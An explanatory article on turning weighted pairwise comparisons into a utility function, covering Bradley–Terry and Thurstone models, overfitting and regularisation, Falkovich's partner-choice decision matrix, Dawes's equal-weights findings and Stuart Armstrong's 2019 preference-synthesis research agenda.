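# Building a human utility function from weighted pairwise comparisons with machine learning, without overfitting

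## How comparisons become numbers, and what overfitting is

A utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Economists and philosophers use such functions to describe what a person prefers, and AI researchers use them to specify what a machine should aim at. People cannot readily state these numbers, but they can usually make a pairwise comparison, a judgement that one of two options is better than the other. For example, someone can usually say whether she would rather spend the evening with friends or with a book, even though she could not say how many points either evening is worth. An AI that maximises utility needs a number for every outcome, including the great majority that nobody has ever compared with anything.

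In 2019, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed collecting many small comparisons from one person, weighting each by its strength, and using standard machine learning to generalise and combine them into a single utility function. The Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) explains that people would still have to supply the assumptions, the definitions and the method of synthesis.

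### Order and distance

At a minimum, comparisons can tell us how a person ranks the options. A utility function is called ordinal if its numbers represent only this ranking, so 1, 2 and 3 work as well as 1, 2 and 1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states that such a function exists for a finite set of options exactly when the person's preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if she can rank any two options, ties allowed, and transitive if, whenever she ranks B at least as high as A and C at least as high as B, she also ranks C at least as high as A. Preferences may well be incomplete when the options differ a lot in kind. The entry's example is a choice between two more people learning to read and two more people reaching the age of sixty.

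An agent that acts under uncertainty needs more than an ordering of outcomes. Suppose one gamble gives even chances of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives even chances of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But if the numbers only represent an order, we can replace the 5 with a 10, since the four outcomes stay in the same order. The averages are then 3 and 5, so the second gamble looks better, even though nothing about the person has changed.

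Cardinal numbers close this gap because they also measure the distances between options. They work like temperatures in Celsius: the step from 27 to 29 degrees equals the step from 41 to 43, but 40 degrees is not twice as hot as 20, because the zero is a convention. Multiplying a cardinal utility function by a positive number and adding a constant changes only its unit and zero. The new function describes the same person equally well, because every difference keeps its size relative to the others. We can therefore say that one improvement is twice as large as another, but not that one outcome is twice as good as another. Because the unit is arbitrary, two people's numbers don't share one, and adding them together requires a further assumption.

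### Where the distances come from

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, used choices between lotteries to measure how strongly a person prefers one option to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the method with a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. She chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery for Cardiff or Amsterdam, and the chance of Cardiff is varied until she has no preference between the two. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 0.75. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok gets 4, which is still three quarters of the way up.

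The calculation assumes that she values a lottery at the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their chances. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences over lotteries are complete and transitive, and meet a few further conditions, behaves as if she did. Real people often break those conditions. Even for someone who meets them, the lottery numbers combine how much she likes each prize with how she feels about risk. A traveller who hates gambling will demand a high chance of Cardiff before she gives up a guaranteed trip to Bangkok, so the more she dislikes risk, the higher her score for Bangkok, even if she likes the city no more than before.

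A more direct way to measure the gap between two options is to ask people how much better one is than the other. Franz Alt showed in 1936 that one can build cardinal utility without any lotteries, from judgements about which of two changes is the greater improvement. If someone puts A above B by 2 and B above C by 3, she should put A above C by 5. If she says 4 instead, no set of scores matches all three answers. The usual remedy is to pick the scores with the smallest total squared error, which spreads the discrepancy evenly and gives gaps of 1.67, 2.67 and 4.33. Vilfredo Pareto argued early in the twentieth century that nobody had an accurate way to measure amounts of pleasure, and that social scientists should therefore use only the order of people's preferences (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Preferences*, 2006). A person's answer of 4 may reflect her habits with rating scales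 as much as what she cares about.

The remaining source is repetition, which most machine learning from comparisons relies on. People do not always answer the same question the same way. If someone nearly always picks A over B, but picks B over C only slightly more than half the time, the first gap may be wide and the second narrow. Turning this into numbers requires a formula that links the size of a gap to how often each option is picked.

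### Two formulas for repeated choices

In the Bradley–Terry model the chance that a person chooses A over B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that equals one half when the gap is zero and approaches 1 as the gap grows. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Ernst Zermelo, who used it in 1929 to estimate playing strengths, and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who formalised it in 1952. Solving for the gap gives the logarithm of the odds: u(A) − u(B) = ln(P / (1 − P)).

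Louis Thurstone's model, from 1927, starts with a picture of what happens in the person's head. Every time she judges, she draws a value for each option from a normal distribution (the bell curve) centred on that option's score, and she picks the option with the higher draw. If all the bell curves have the same spread σ and the draws are independent, then

P(A over B) = Φ((u(A) − u(B)) / (σ√2))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The Bradley–Terry model has the same story behind it with a differently shaped noise curve in place of the normal one.

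If a person prefers A to B in 73 of 100 judgements, the Bradley–Terry gap between them is ln(73/27), or about 1. If she also prefers B to C in 73 of 100, the gap from A to C is about 2, and the model predicts that she will choose A over C about 88% of the time, even though she has never compared the two. Thurstone's formula gives 89%, so the choice of formula hardly matters so far.

The choice of noise curve matters when one option wins almost every time. If the better option in one pair wins 99 times in 100, the gap between its options is 4.6 times as wide as the gap in the 73-in-100 pair under Bradley–Terry, but 3.8 times as wide under Thurstone. Cardinal numbers are supposed to make such ratios meaningful, yet here the ratio depends on which curve the analyst picked. Telling the two curves apart from choices alone takes a great deal of data, because they differ mainly where one option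 almost never loses.

The unit of a Bradley–Terry scale is also suspect, because it depends on how erratic the person's choices are. The comparisons don't fix the scale's zero, since adding the same constant to every score changes no difference, but they do fix one point as the gap at which she picks the higher-scored option 73% of the time. If she concentrates harder and her noise falls by half, all her fitted gaps double, even though what she wants hasn't changed.

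These assumptions let Bradley–Terry predict choices between options that nobody has been asked to compare. With 50 options there are 1,225 pairs, and a table with a separate frequency for each would fit any data perfectly but could not make such predictions. Bradley–Terry has only 49 gaps to estimate. In principle, it can also measure differences too small to notice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, yet a person who takes her coffee black clearly prefers the first cup to the last. If neighbouring cups are 0.01 apart on a Bradley–Terry scale, she picks the better of two neighbours 50.25% of the time and the better of the two end cups more than 99.99% of the time. It would take roughly 160,000 tastings of one neighbouring pair to show that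 the gap between them is not zero, so comparisons between cups some way apart are more useful.

Giving each option a single score cannot represent circular preferences. Suppose a car buyer compares A with B on speed, B with C on safety and C with A on looks, and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each in 73 of 100 judgements. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three cars the same score, so it predicts a 50% chance of either choice in every pair. People disagree about whether this removes an error or a real preference. The standard argument for calling it an error is the money pump, in which someone with circular preferences pays a little for each swap until she has her original car back and less money. Larry Temkin and others reply that different comparisons may rightly depend on different features.

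### Overfitting in a single pair

Fitting the model means choosing the scores that make the observed answers as probable as possible, which is called maximum likelihood. This gives the gap of 0.99 above. Another hundred judgements by the same person might easily have come out at 69 or 77, which would have made the gap 0.80 or 1.21, so the fit partly reflects accidents of the sample. A model overfits when it matches the noise or accidents in its data and so predicts new cases less accurately, and this can happen with only one pair of options.

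Suppose A beats B in all ten comparisons. Any finite gap between their utilities gives B some chance of winning, so a wider gap always makes ten straight wins for A more probable, and the best-fitting gap is infinite. Ten answers are too few to support that conclusion, because someone who chooses A 90% of the time in the long run, a true gap of about 2.2, still has a 35% chance of choosing A ten times in a row.

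The same thing can happen to a whole set of options even if most of the pairs in it are contested. Fang and colleagues cite Lester Ford's 1957 result that finite best-fitting scores exist only if, however one divides the options into two groups, some option in each group has beaten some option in the other. If a person prefers every outcome in which nobody dies to every outcome in which somebody does, her answers will violate this condition, and the gap between the two groups' scores will go to infinity. This happens however many questions she answers and however much she wavers within each group. Firm moral priorities tend to look like this, so the problem is less unusual for values than for tennis players.

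The usual cure is regularisation, a penalty or constraint that keeps a fitted model simple or its numbers small. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a university course, uses the most common version: subtract from the fit a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared scores. With B's score held at zero, A's score is the gap d, and with a penalty of half its square the task is to maximise

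10 · ln(1 / (1 + e^−d)) − d²/2

The maximum is where d = 10 / (1 + e^d), which gives a gap of about 1.63. The model now predicts that A wins 84% of the time, which is more cautious and more sensible than the certainty that ten wins alone would suggest.

The table shows the result of the same calculation for other numbers of unanimous answers, and for a penalty one tenth as heavy, to help show how much of that 1.63 comes from the person.

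| Judgements, all won by A | Gap without penalty | Gap with penalty d²/2 | Gap with penalty d²/20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | 0.40 | 1.63 |
| 10 | infinite | 1.63 | 3.36 |
| 100 | infinite | 3.36 | 5.25 |
| 1,000 | infinite | 5.25 | 7.23 |

**When the answers are unanimous, the fitted number depends on the penalty and the sample size, not on the strength of the preference.** If we ask someone a hundred times whether she would rather have 101 euros or 100, and a hundred times whether she would rather keep her right hand or lose it, she will presumably answer each question the same way every time, and the model will put the gap at 3.36 in both cases. If we ask the first question a thousand times and the second only ten times, the fitted gap for the extra euro will be more than three times the gap for the hand.

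According to the Stanford course, penalising squared scores is mathematically the same as assuming beforehand that the scores come from a normal distribution around zero, and a heavier penalty corresponds to a narrower distribution. If the analyst has good grounds for that assumption, apart from the ten answers themselves, 1.63 is a reasonable estimate. In practice, though, people usually choose the penalty that gives the best predictions.

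### Testing on comparisons the model has not seen

To find out which model predicts best, the Stanford course fits the scores on a random 80% of the comparisons and tests them on the other 20%. A model that does well on the first part and badly on the second has overfitted. Because a single split may be lucky, the course recommends cross-validation, which means dividing the comparisons into five or ten parts, holding out each part in turn, averaging the results, and choosing the penalty with the best average. If the penalty is too light, the scores fit the noise, and if it is too heavy, they all shrink towards zero and the model gives each option a chance close to 50% in every comparison.

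Choosing the penalty by testing on held-out answers works well for contested comparisons but doesn't help with unanimous ones. If A won all ten comparisons, any two held-out answers are also wins for A, so a wider gap always predicts them better and the best test score comes with no penalty. If the data include other pairs, those pairs will determine the penalty, and the unanimous pair's number will depend on evidence about them.

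The course advises holding out comparisons rather than options, because an option absent from the fitting data would have no score. The test then measures how well the model predicts new pairings of familiar options. A utility function that should cover every outcome must also score new options, which is harder and requires the score to depend on features the options share. One of the course's exercises has 50 answers from a language model, each described by eight numbers, and only 200 comparisons between them, about 10% of which are wrong. In this artificial example, the true utility is a weighted sum of the eight numbers. An analyst who assumes this can fit eight weights instead of 50 separate scores, and can then score any new answer described by the same eight numbers. Reward models, which are neural networks that score an AI system's outputs, extend this idea to features the network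 learns. The scores of new options depend mostly on the assumed relationship between features and utility, which held-out pairs of familiar options test only weakly.

The most common summary of such a test is held-out accuracy, the share of unseen comparisons in which the model gave the higher score to the option the person chose. It has a ceiling. If a person chooses one option over another 73% of the time, even a model with the true scores can't predict that choice correctly more than 73% of the time on average. More important, accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying them all by fifty would not change it. A model can therefore have excellent held-out accuracy even if the gaps between its scores are meaningless, which is a problem if the model was built to measure those gaps. Calibration is a stricter check. Among pairs where the model gives the higher-scored option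 a 70% chance of being chosen, the person should choose that option about 70% of the time. If the scores pass, their gaps are right in the specific sense that they describe how reliably the person chooses.

How reliably someone chooses one option over another still doesn't measure how much the difference matters to her. Someone may waver for weeks between two careers, and split 55 to 45 if she could somehow choose a hundred times, because both would shape her life and both have a lot going for them. She never wavers between 101 euros and 100. A perfectly calibrated model will assign a small gap to the careers and a very large one to the euro, and it will predict her choices correctly in both cases. The small gap is defensible if the two careers really are about equally good for her, but no reading of "how much she cares" justifies a much larger gap for the euro.

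According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgement that explains a choice. Some economists would say that a preference is just a disposition to choose, so there is nothing behind the choices to get wrong. On the first view, things other than preferences can also explain choices. For example, a tired respondent may drift towards whichever option appears first on the screen. A model that includes screen position will predict her answers better than one that leaves it out, but counting that drift as part of what she values would be a mistake. Testing the model on held-out answers will not expose this mistake, because those answers contain the same drift.

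## A partner-choice spreadsheet: weights for goals chosen by hand

Armstrong contrasted his 2019 proposal with a spreadsheet that Jacob Falkovich had used to choose between two girlfriends. Falkovich wrote in 2017 on his blog, Putanumonit, that he was dating both women, whom he calls Sarah and Terese, in spring 2015, and by May he had to break up with one. He changed his mind several times a day, so he built a decision matrix, a table that scores every option on every attribute and adds up the results.

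Falkovich starts with a list of attributes. To check that the list is complete, he imagines an option that offers everything on it and nothing else. If a car buyer lists only cost and travel time, a cardboard box that costs $2,000 a year and teleports her to work after half an hour would be as good as a car with the same cost and travel time. If she wouldn't be content with the box, the list needs more attributes. He then gives each attribute a scale, with reference points that are not among the options. On his fluffiness scale for pets, a snail scores 1, a short-haired dog 3 and the fluffiest bunny 5, which makes it easy to score a hedgehog as 2.

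Next, the buyer chooses a weight for each attribute, which depends on the unit she measures it in. She can compare price with acceleration only in specific amounts, such as whether $1,000 matters more to her than one second off the time from 0 to 60 miles an hour. If she measures price in dollars instead of thousands of dollars, she must divide its weight by 1,000, or price will dominate the total. She then scores all the options on one attribute before moving to the next, to guard against the halo effect, in which a good overall impression of an option raises all its scores. Finally, she multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the products for each option.

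Falkovich used 15 characteristics in five categories: everyday friendship, looks and sex, social life, building a future, and reciprocity (whether attraction and admiration are mutual). He divided 100 points among them, giving 27 each to reciprocity and everyday friendship, 8 to social life, and 38 in total to the other two categories. He expected Sarah to score slightly higher than Terese, but Terese scored much higher. Two days later he broke up with Sarah, and by the time he wrote the post he and Terese were engaged.

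The engagement is weak evidence for the weights. Nobody knows how things would have gone with Sarah, and Falkovich says he can't tell whether the matrix changed his decision. He also noticed that the women from his best relationships scored higher than those from short flings. This is a better test, but he had used his ex-girlfriends to set the scales, so they were not new cases.

### Where his numbers came from

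According to Armstrong, Falkovich ranked the possible partners on each subgoal by comparing two at a time, and built cardinal scores from these comparisons. In the Putanumonit post, Falkovich instead describes setting his scales mostly by ranking ex-girlfriends and female friends, rating Sarah and Terese on those scales, and dividing the 100 points by hand. He chose the weights and the sizes of the gaps on his scales by introspection. He recommends comparing options two at a time to find the weights, but did not do so himself.

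Falkovich's weights also reflect how well he could judge each goal and how much it varied among the women he dated. He thought reciprocity deserved 50 points, since it is half the relationship, but he cut it to 27 because he knew little about what the two women thought of him. He lowered the weight of "will be a great mom" because it is hard to judge after a month of dating. He also lowered the weight of looks and sex because he had found every woman he ever dated very attractive, so the category did little to separate them.

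These discounts make sense for a decision in May 2015, but they make the result a poor utility function. If Terese had told him in June exactly how she felt about him, 27 points would have been too few, although what he wanted from a relationship wouldn't have changed. He could instead have kept the 50 points and moved his uncertain scores towards the middle of the scale. That would have affected the May choice in much the same way, and he could have updated the scores later without changing the weights.

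### Getting weights from ranked options

The method Falkovich recommends for serious weighting comes from companies that need to set prices. Market researchers call it conjoint analysis. The analyst invents options that differ on several attributes, and the respondent ranks them by comparing two at a time. A linear regression then finds the weights whose sum comes closest to the ranks, as measured by squared error. Suppose a buyer ranks six invented cars like this:

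| Price | Seconds from 0 to 60 | Rank score (6 = best) |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 5 | 6 |
| $22,000 | 5 | 5 |
| $20,000 | 8 | 4 |
| $24,000 | 5 | 3 |
| $22,000 | 8 | 2 |
| $24,000 | 8 | 1 |

Because every price appears with every speed, we can calculate the regression weights from the averages. The five-second cars average 4.67 and the eight-second cars 2.33, so each extra second lowers a car's average by 0.78 places. Cars at $20,000 average 5 and cars at $24,000 average 2, so each extra $1,000 lowers it by 0.75 places. Dividing 0.78 by 0.75 gives 1.04, so saving a second is worth about $1,040 to this buyer.

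The figure is less exact than it looks. In 12 of the 15 pairs, one car is at least as good on both attributes, so choosing it involves no trade-off. Only the other three pairs provide information about the buyer's exchange rate. In two of them she pays $2,000 extra to save three seconds, and in the third she refuses to pay $4,000 extra for the same saving. Anyone who values a saved second at between $667 and $1,333 would rank the cars the same way. The regression produces a number near the middle because it treats the ranks as equally spaced, which the buyer never said they were. This is why Falkovich advises inventing options that each do well on some attributes and badly on others.

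With fewer cars the method breaks down. If the buyer ranks only the $22,000 car that needs five seconds, the $20,000 car that needs eight, and the $24,000 car that needs five, in that order, the regression values a second at $1,000. If she swaps the first two, a second is worth nothing, and if she swaps the last two instead, it is worth $2,000. The fit is perfect every time because the regression has three numbers to adjust (two weights and a constant) and only three ranks to match. With 15 characteristics and 16 ranked partners, it would normally reproduce any order perfectly, even a random one, so the weights would be meaningless.

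### Do fitted weights beat equal ones?

Robyn Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, wrote that fitted weights usually predict new cases no better than equal weights do unless there are at least 15 to 20 observations per predictor. Falkovich's 15 characteristics would therefore require 225 to 300 ranked options, and sorting even 225 takes more than 1,400 pairwise comparisons. The true minimum depends on how noisy the data are, and a careful person's rankings of invented cars may be less noisy than the outcomes psychologists try to predict.

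With equal weighting, people still have to choose the predictors and decide whether each one raises or lowers the predicted outcome. The analyst then puts the predictors on a common scale and adds them up. The table gives Dawes's results as correlations with the outcome, where 1 is perfect prediction.

| Outcome | People | Predictors | Human judges | Fitted weights, same data | Fitted weights, new cases | Equal weights |
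|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 861 | 11 | .28 | .46 | .46 | .34 |
| First-year graduate grades | 90 | 10 | .33 and .37 | .69 | .57 | .60 |
| Later faculty ratings | 111 | 3 | .19 | .54 | .38 | .48 |

The drop in correlation from "same data" to "new cases" shows the overfitting. With 78 patients per predictor, the correlation doesn't drop, and fitted weights clearly do best. With nine students per predictor, it falls from .69 to .57, though the gap between .57 and .60 is too small to mean much in a sample of 90. The correlation also falls sharply for the faculty ratings, where the analysts fitted the weights on half the sample, or about 18 students per predictor. The judges' .19 in that row comes from only 23 students.

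Dawes also tried equal weights on couples, subtracting how often they argued from how often they had sex. Of 30 happy couples, 28 had sex more often than they argued, while all 12 unhappy couples argued more often. In two later samples, the difference correlated .40 and .81 with self-rated happiness. The higher figure may be inflated, because those couples rated their happiness after keeping count. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, recommends asking about the relationship first, both for this reason and because one woman filed for divorce after seeing her totals.

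Equal weights do so well because getting a weight somewhat wrong makes predictions only slightly worse. *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (Wainer, 1976) shows that with uncorrelated predictors on a common scale, the share of variance lost is the square of the error in the weight. Using .8 where .9 is correct loses only 1%. If the true weights are spread evenly between .25 and .75, setting them all to .5 loses about 2% per predictor on average. (Wainer prints half that figure, apparently because the derivation doesn't divide by the width of the interval.) Equal weights also can't overfit, since nobody estimates them from the data.

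Dana and Dawes (2004), in *The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Predictions*, compared simple weights with regression on large real and synthetic data sets. They advised against regression weights unless errors are tiny or there are more than 100 observations per predictor. *Notes on "The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Prediction"* (2018), a post on the statistics blog Minimally Sufficient, explains the result as extreme regularisation, because equal weights are biased but don't vary from sample to sample. The post also objects that an analyst with more data should be willing to fit a more complex model. Nelson (2018), in *Simpler Isn't Better*, partly repeated the 2004 simulations with assumptions closer to real social science. The simple weights performed quite differently from how Dana and Dawes had described, and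 Nelson recommends keeping ordinary regression unless the analyst has strong prior knowledge of how the model's parameters are related.

One reason not to apply the case for equal weights to a person's values is that it depends on the predictors correlating positively, or at least not negatively. Dawes notes that X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate at .80 when X and Y are unrelated. But if X and Y correlate at −.80, the two sums don't correlate at all. Hard choices tend to involve negatively correlated goals. Once a buyer has discarded every car that is both slower and more expensive than another, the faster cars left are the more expensive ones, and her choice depends on the weights. Falkovich faced a similar choice, since Sarah suited his daily life in New York and Terese suited his worldview.

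The other, more basic reason is that Dawes could check the weights against grades and diagnoses recorded separately, whereas there will never be a record of how many points social life should have had. The closest comparison in his article comes from models fitted to the judges' own predictions, which is roughly what conjoint analysis does with a buyer's rankings. When Illinois students predicted grades, the models' predictions correlated .50 with the actual grades, against .33 for the students' own, perhaps because a formula removes a judge's inconsistencies. Equal weights reached .60, but they don't describe what the judges thought important. If a man cares nine times as much about honesty as about shared hobbies, equal weights misrepresent his preferences, even if they predict well whether he will be happy.

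### What a weighted sum leaves out

A weighted sum counts every step on a scale equally. One of Falkovich's readers asked about a driver who wants to out-accelerate every other car but doesn't care by how much. Falkovich suggested converting acceleration into a desirability score from 1 to 5, with each step adding the same enjoyment. This works, but the driver must judge by introspection how large each improvement feels, which is the kind of cardinal judgement the regression was supposed to replace. Falkovich adds that the curve relating an attribute to its desirability rarely matters unless it bends sharply, the options vary a lot and the attribute has a high weight.

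Adding the scores also treats the value of each attribute as independent of the others. Falkovich's matrix gives 27 of its 100 points to reciprocity, so a woman who was perfect in every other respect but felt nothing for him would score 73 and beat a woman who scored 70% on everything, including her feelings for him. Giving reciprocity its full 50 points would reverse this result, but a woman with no interest in him could still beat one who scored 45% on everything, including reciprocity. Multiplying the rest of the score by reciprocity would fit his remark about half the relationship better than adding the two.

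Dawes's evidence suggests that such interactions often do little harm. In one experiment, the researchers gave each ellipse a value of ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k are its size, eccentricity and greyness. The formula consists entirely of interactions, yet a plain sum of the three attributes correlated .97 with it. Dawes explains that sums work well when a higher value on each attribute predicts a better outcome whatever the values of the others. But a sum that correlates highly with the formula across a set can still be badly wrong on unusual items. For example, 3, 3 and 3 add up to 9, as do 9, 0 and 0, but the formula gives 27 for the first set and 0 for the second.

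### Choosing the goals

Falkovich wrote his list of goals himself, after reviewing his past relationships and reading several books, whereas Armstrong wants machine learning to form the goals from the comparisons. Dawes gives some support to choosing goals by hand, because he found that people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining it. In a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, doctors' overall severity ratings did not predict survival time, but a regression on the features the same doctors had coded from the biopsies did predict it.

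Even a good list of goals can count the same thing twice. In the 1970s, when Denver's police wanted a new bullet, policymakers named three criteria: stopping power, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. They could not agree on weights, so the researchers Hammond and Adelman weighted all three equally. But the ballistics experts' ratings for the two risks were almost identical, so about two thirds of the total weight went to a single property. When all criteria are weighted equally, splitting a goal into more criteria gives it more weight. Falkovich could guard against this by fixing the points for each category before dividing them among its characteristics, but only if he noticed which characteristics overlapped.

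Leaving out a goal is harder to correct, because a regression can't weight an attribute that isn't on the list. Doctors can eventually compare their features with survival times, whereas Falkovich's last step is to look at the totals and ask himself what he feels. If the result bothers him, he may have forgotten something that matters to him, or he may be having the kind of gut reaction he built the matrix to overrule.

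## Armstrong's 2019 proposal: goals learned from weighted comparisons

Falkovich chose his own goals and divided the points among them by hand. In Armstrong's proposal, a research agenda he posted online in June 2019, an AI would instead infer the goals and their weights from one person's comparisons. Armstrong estimated at least a 10% chance that this approach leads to a safe AI, and a 95% chance that some of its ideas would help other approaches.

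### Partial preferences

Armstrong starts from what he calls partial preferences, which are preferences within a person's mental model that contrast two situations on one point, all else equal. For example, a woman who decides not to walk down an alley in case she gets mugged imagines an evening with a mugging and one without, ignoring her job, the weather and nearly everything else. Each partial preference has a weight that measures its intensity. Only the ratios between weights matter, since the unit of the final utility function is arbitrary.

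Armstrong admits that he is choosing to call these mental contrasts her preferences. This is a normative assumption, meaning one about which facts about a person count as her preferences. He needs one because he holds that behaviour alone never settles what someone prefers, even for an observer who favours simple explanations. The choice affects what an AI would do. Suppose the woman wants to date a man because she thinks he would make her happy and respected. Her behaviour suggests that she wants the man, but her mental model contains wishes for happiness and respect. If she is wrong about him, an AI that follows Armstrong's method will steer her away from him.

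The AI therefore has to work out what her mental models contain. To find "I wish I was rich" in a brain, it must identify which pattern of activity stands for "rich". Linking an internal symbol to the thing it stands for is called symbol grounding. Armstrong would treat a pattern as standing for wealth if it predicts actual wealth. He warns against overfitting here too, because among millions of complicated combinations of brain signals, some will match her bank balance by accident. Until brain scanners improve, he would rely on psychology and on what people say when they are likely to tell the truth.

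### One-step questions

People hold only a few mental models in mind at once, so the AI has to ask questions to bring up most of them, and a question can create a preference that wasn't there before. To avoid this, Armstrong proposes one-step hypotheticals, which describe an imagined situation so briefly that hearing the description is unlikely to change what the person values. For example, the AI could say "Imagine that you and your family are in space", but not tell a long story about life in space, because the story could lead the person towards a particular answer.

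Some short questions lead to a long chain of reasoning. In *Simple and composite partial preferences*, Armstrong imagines that the fire at Notre-Dame threatens a relic said to be part of the True Cross. Ten firefighters could save it, with a 10% chance that all ten die. He considers the relic's history, the millions who might enjoy it, the firefighters' acceptance of risk and their youth. He decides against sending them in, though a lower risk would change his mind. He finds seven separate preferences in this reasoning, so he calls it a collection and doesn't count his answer as a partial preference. A simple partial preference would be an immediate reaction, such as that no object of merely sentimental value is worth a human life, or that saving a relic that millions have worshipped is easily worth ten lives.

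This rule makes the answers harder to manipulate, but it also excludes considered judgement. The two immediate reactions contradict each other, and both ignore the size of the risk, which mattered to Armstrong once he thought about it. If the synthesis works, it will combine the seven simple preferences at least as well as he did, but if it fails, the utility function will reflect people's immediate reactions.

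The answers also have to come from a particular period, because people change. Armstrong aims to capture someone's preferences at one moment, and considers averaging over a shorter or longer period. Averaging over a short period overfits to passing urges. If a friend of the woman's were mugged on Monday, a function built from that week's answers might favor keeping her indoors for life. A longer period gives her values time to drift and an AI time to manipulate them. Testing on held-out answers doesn't show which length is right, because answers from the same week are affected by the same fright, and answers from ten years later reflect what she wants by then.

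Some one-step questions concern extreme situations, such as heaven and hell, or what to do if plants were conscious. Armstrong would give the answers less weight, however sure the person feels, because the person has no experience of such situations and the concepts may no longer apply. A conscious plant, for example, may not be a plant in the usual sense. People also tend to overestimate how long reaching a goal will satisfy them. Armstrong adds that when data are sparse and unreliable, the model's assumptions tend to dominate the result, as the penalty did with ten unanimous answers.

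This discount conflicts with another part of his plan. He worries that a badly extrapolated synthesis of reasonable preferences about autonomy, pain and personal growth could produce a preference for killing everyone, and he relies on a strong preference against killing everyone to prevent this. But everyone's death is a very extreme situation, so the discount would weaken that preference unless the AI can derive it from everyday attitudes to killing.

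### Generalising without overfitting

Once the AI has the partial preferences, Armstrong's first synthesis takes three steps:

1. Group similar partial preferences and generalise each group into a full preference, without overfitting.
2. Use the person's own mental models to work out how much the preferences weigh relative to each other.
3. Combine the weighted preferences into one utility function, again without overfitting.

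A full preference compares all possible situations, but only on the subject of the partial preferences. The woman's reluctance to enter the alley might become a dislike of pain, violence, violation and theft in every possible world, which still doesn't cover friendship or music.

Suppose the AI instead learns a rule that takes one point off any world in which someone mugs her in that alley on that evening, and scores all other worlds equally. The rule agrees perfectly with her answer, but it is useless because it gives the same score to a world in which she is safe and a world in which burglars break into her home every night. Armstrong warns that a utility function could agree with all of someone's partial preferences in this way and still be useless. The AI can also generalize too far. If it takes the alley to stand for all dark places, or for all strangers, it will keep her away from cinemas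 and dinner parties.

When the same options were compared repeatedly, overfitting mostly meant matching noise, but the rule about the alley would be useless even if her answer contained no noise. One comparison is consistent with infinitely many rules for other cases, so something else has to select the rule. Armstrong wants machine learning to do this by grouping similar comparisons and finding a simple description of each group. A few hundred comparisons about muggings, burglaries and pickpockets would eliminate the rule about the single alley.

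But the AI also has to identify which comparisons are similar. A mugging resembles a burglary because both involve theft, and it resembles a fall from a ladder because both can hurt. Armstrong would judge similarity by a concept's "web of connotations", the other ideas that usually accompany it in human experience. In *Full toy model for preference learning*, his later worked example, he assumes that the algorithm will treat differences in a question's phrasing as unimportant.

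Charlie Steiner distinguishes three meanings of generalising well in the comments on his post *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”* (2019). A model may predict more answers of the kind it has already seen. It may predict answers about new situations, like a program that has learned to turn handwritten numbers from 0 to 20 into binary and must now do the same for 33. Or it may give better answers than the people it learned from, like a program that learns an Atari game from human players and then beats them. Held-out comparisons test only the first. A utility function for all possible worlds must also handle new situations, and must handle them better than people do, because people's own answers there may be confused.

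Steiner argues that training data never determine how to generalise beyond them. With today's medicine, someone who wants to be healthy and someone who wants her organs to stay as they are might make the same choices. If technology later allows people to become healthy cyborgs, the first might accept and the second would refuse. A commenter replied that the AI could list every reasonable generalisation, construct cases where they give different answers, and ask the person about those cases. In this example, one question about cyborgs might be enough. Steiner answered that what people say about far-off situations is unreliable. Armstrong gives extreme situations less weight because he has the same doubt, so the questions that best distinguish the generalisations are often the ones whose answers he trusts least.

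### Weights and the weighted sum

Each full preference has its own arbitrary unit, so the AI needs a common scale before it can add them. Armstrong suggests either deriving the scale from general principles or using mental models in which the person trades one thing against another. If the woman would walk ten extra minutes to avoid the alley but not thirty, avoiding it is worth between ten and thirty minutes of walking to her. The AI can then adjust the weights using her preferences about her own preferences. For example, if she wants to become more generous, her generous preferences get more weight.

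Armstrong thinks adding the weighted preferences will usually produce a compromise between conflicting ones. His example is an altruist with murderous tendencies, who could combine charity work with aggressive online games. The table illustrates this with invented numbers.

| Way of life | Altruism (weight 3) | Aggression (weight 1) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity work only | 1.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
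| Violence | −1.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Charity work and aggressive games | 0.9 | 0.6 | 3.3 |

The compromise wins because the games satisfy most of the aggression and take little away from the charity work. If they took up enough time to lower the altruism score to 0.7, the sum would fall to 2.7 and charity work alone would score higher. A sum also has no absolute limits, so violence would score highest if aggression had a weight above about 14. Armstrong accepts this kind of result. His method is meant to correct a person's false beliefs, but an evil person will still get an evil utility function.

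Armstrong leaves how to combine different people's utility functions out of the agenda. In *Combining individual preference utility functions*, he says one reason not to simply add them up is that many people have preferences about how others behave, such as a wish to spread their religion. In *Toy model piece 5: combining partial preferences*, he reports that simple addition fails even for one person's preferences and replaces it with another formula.

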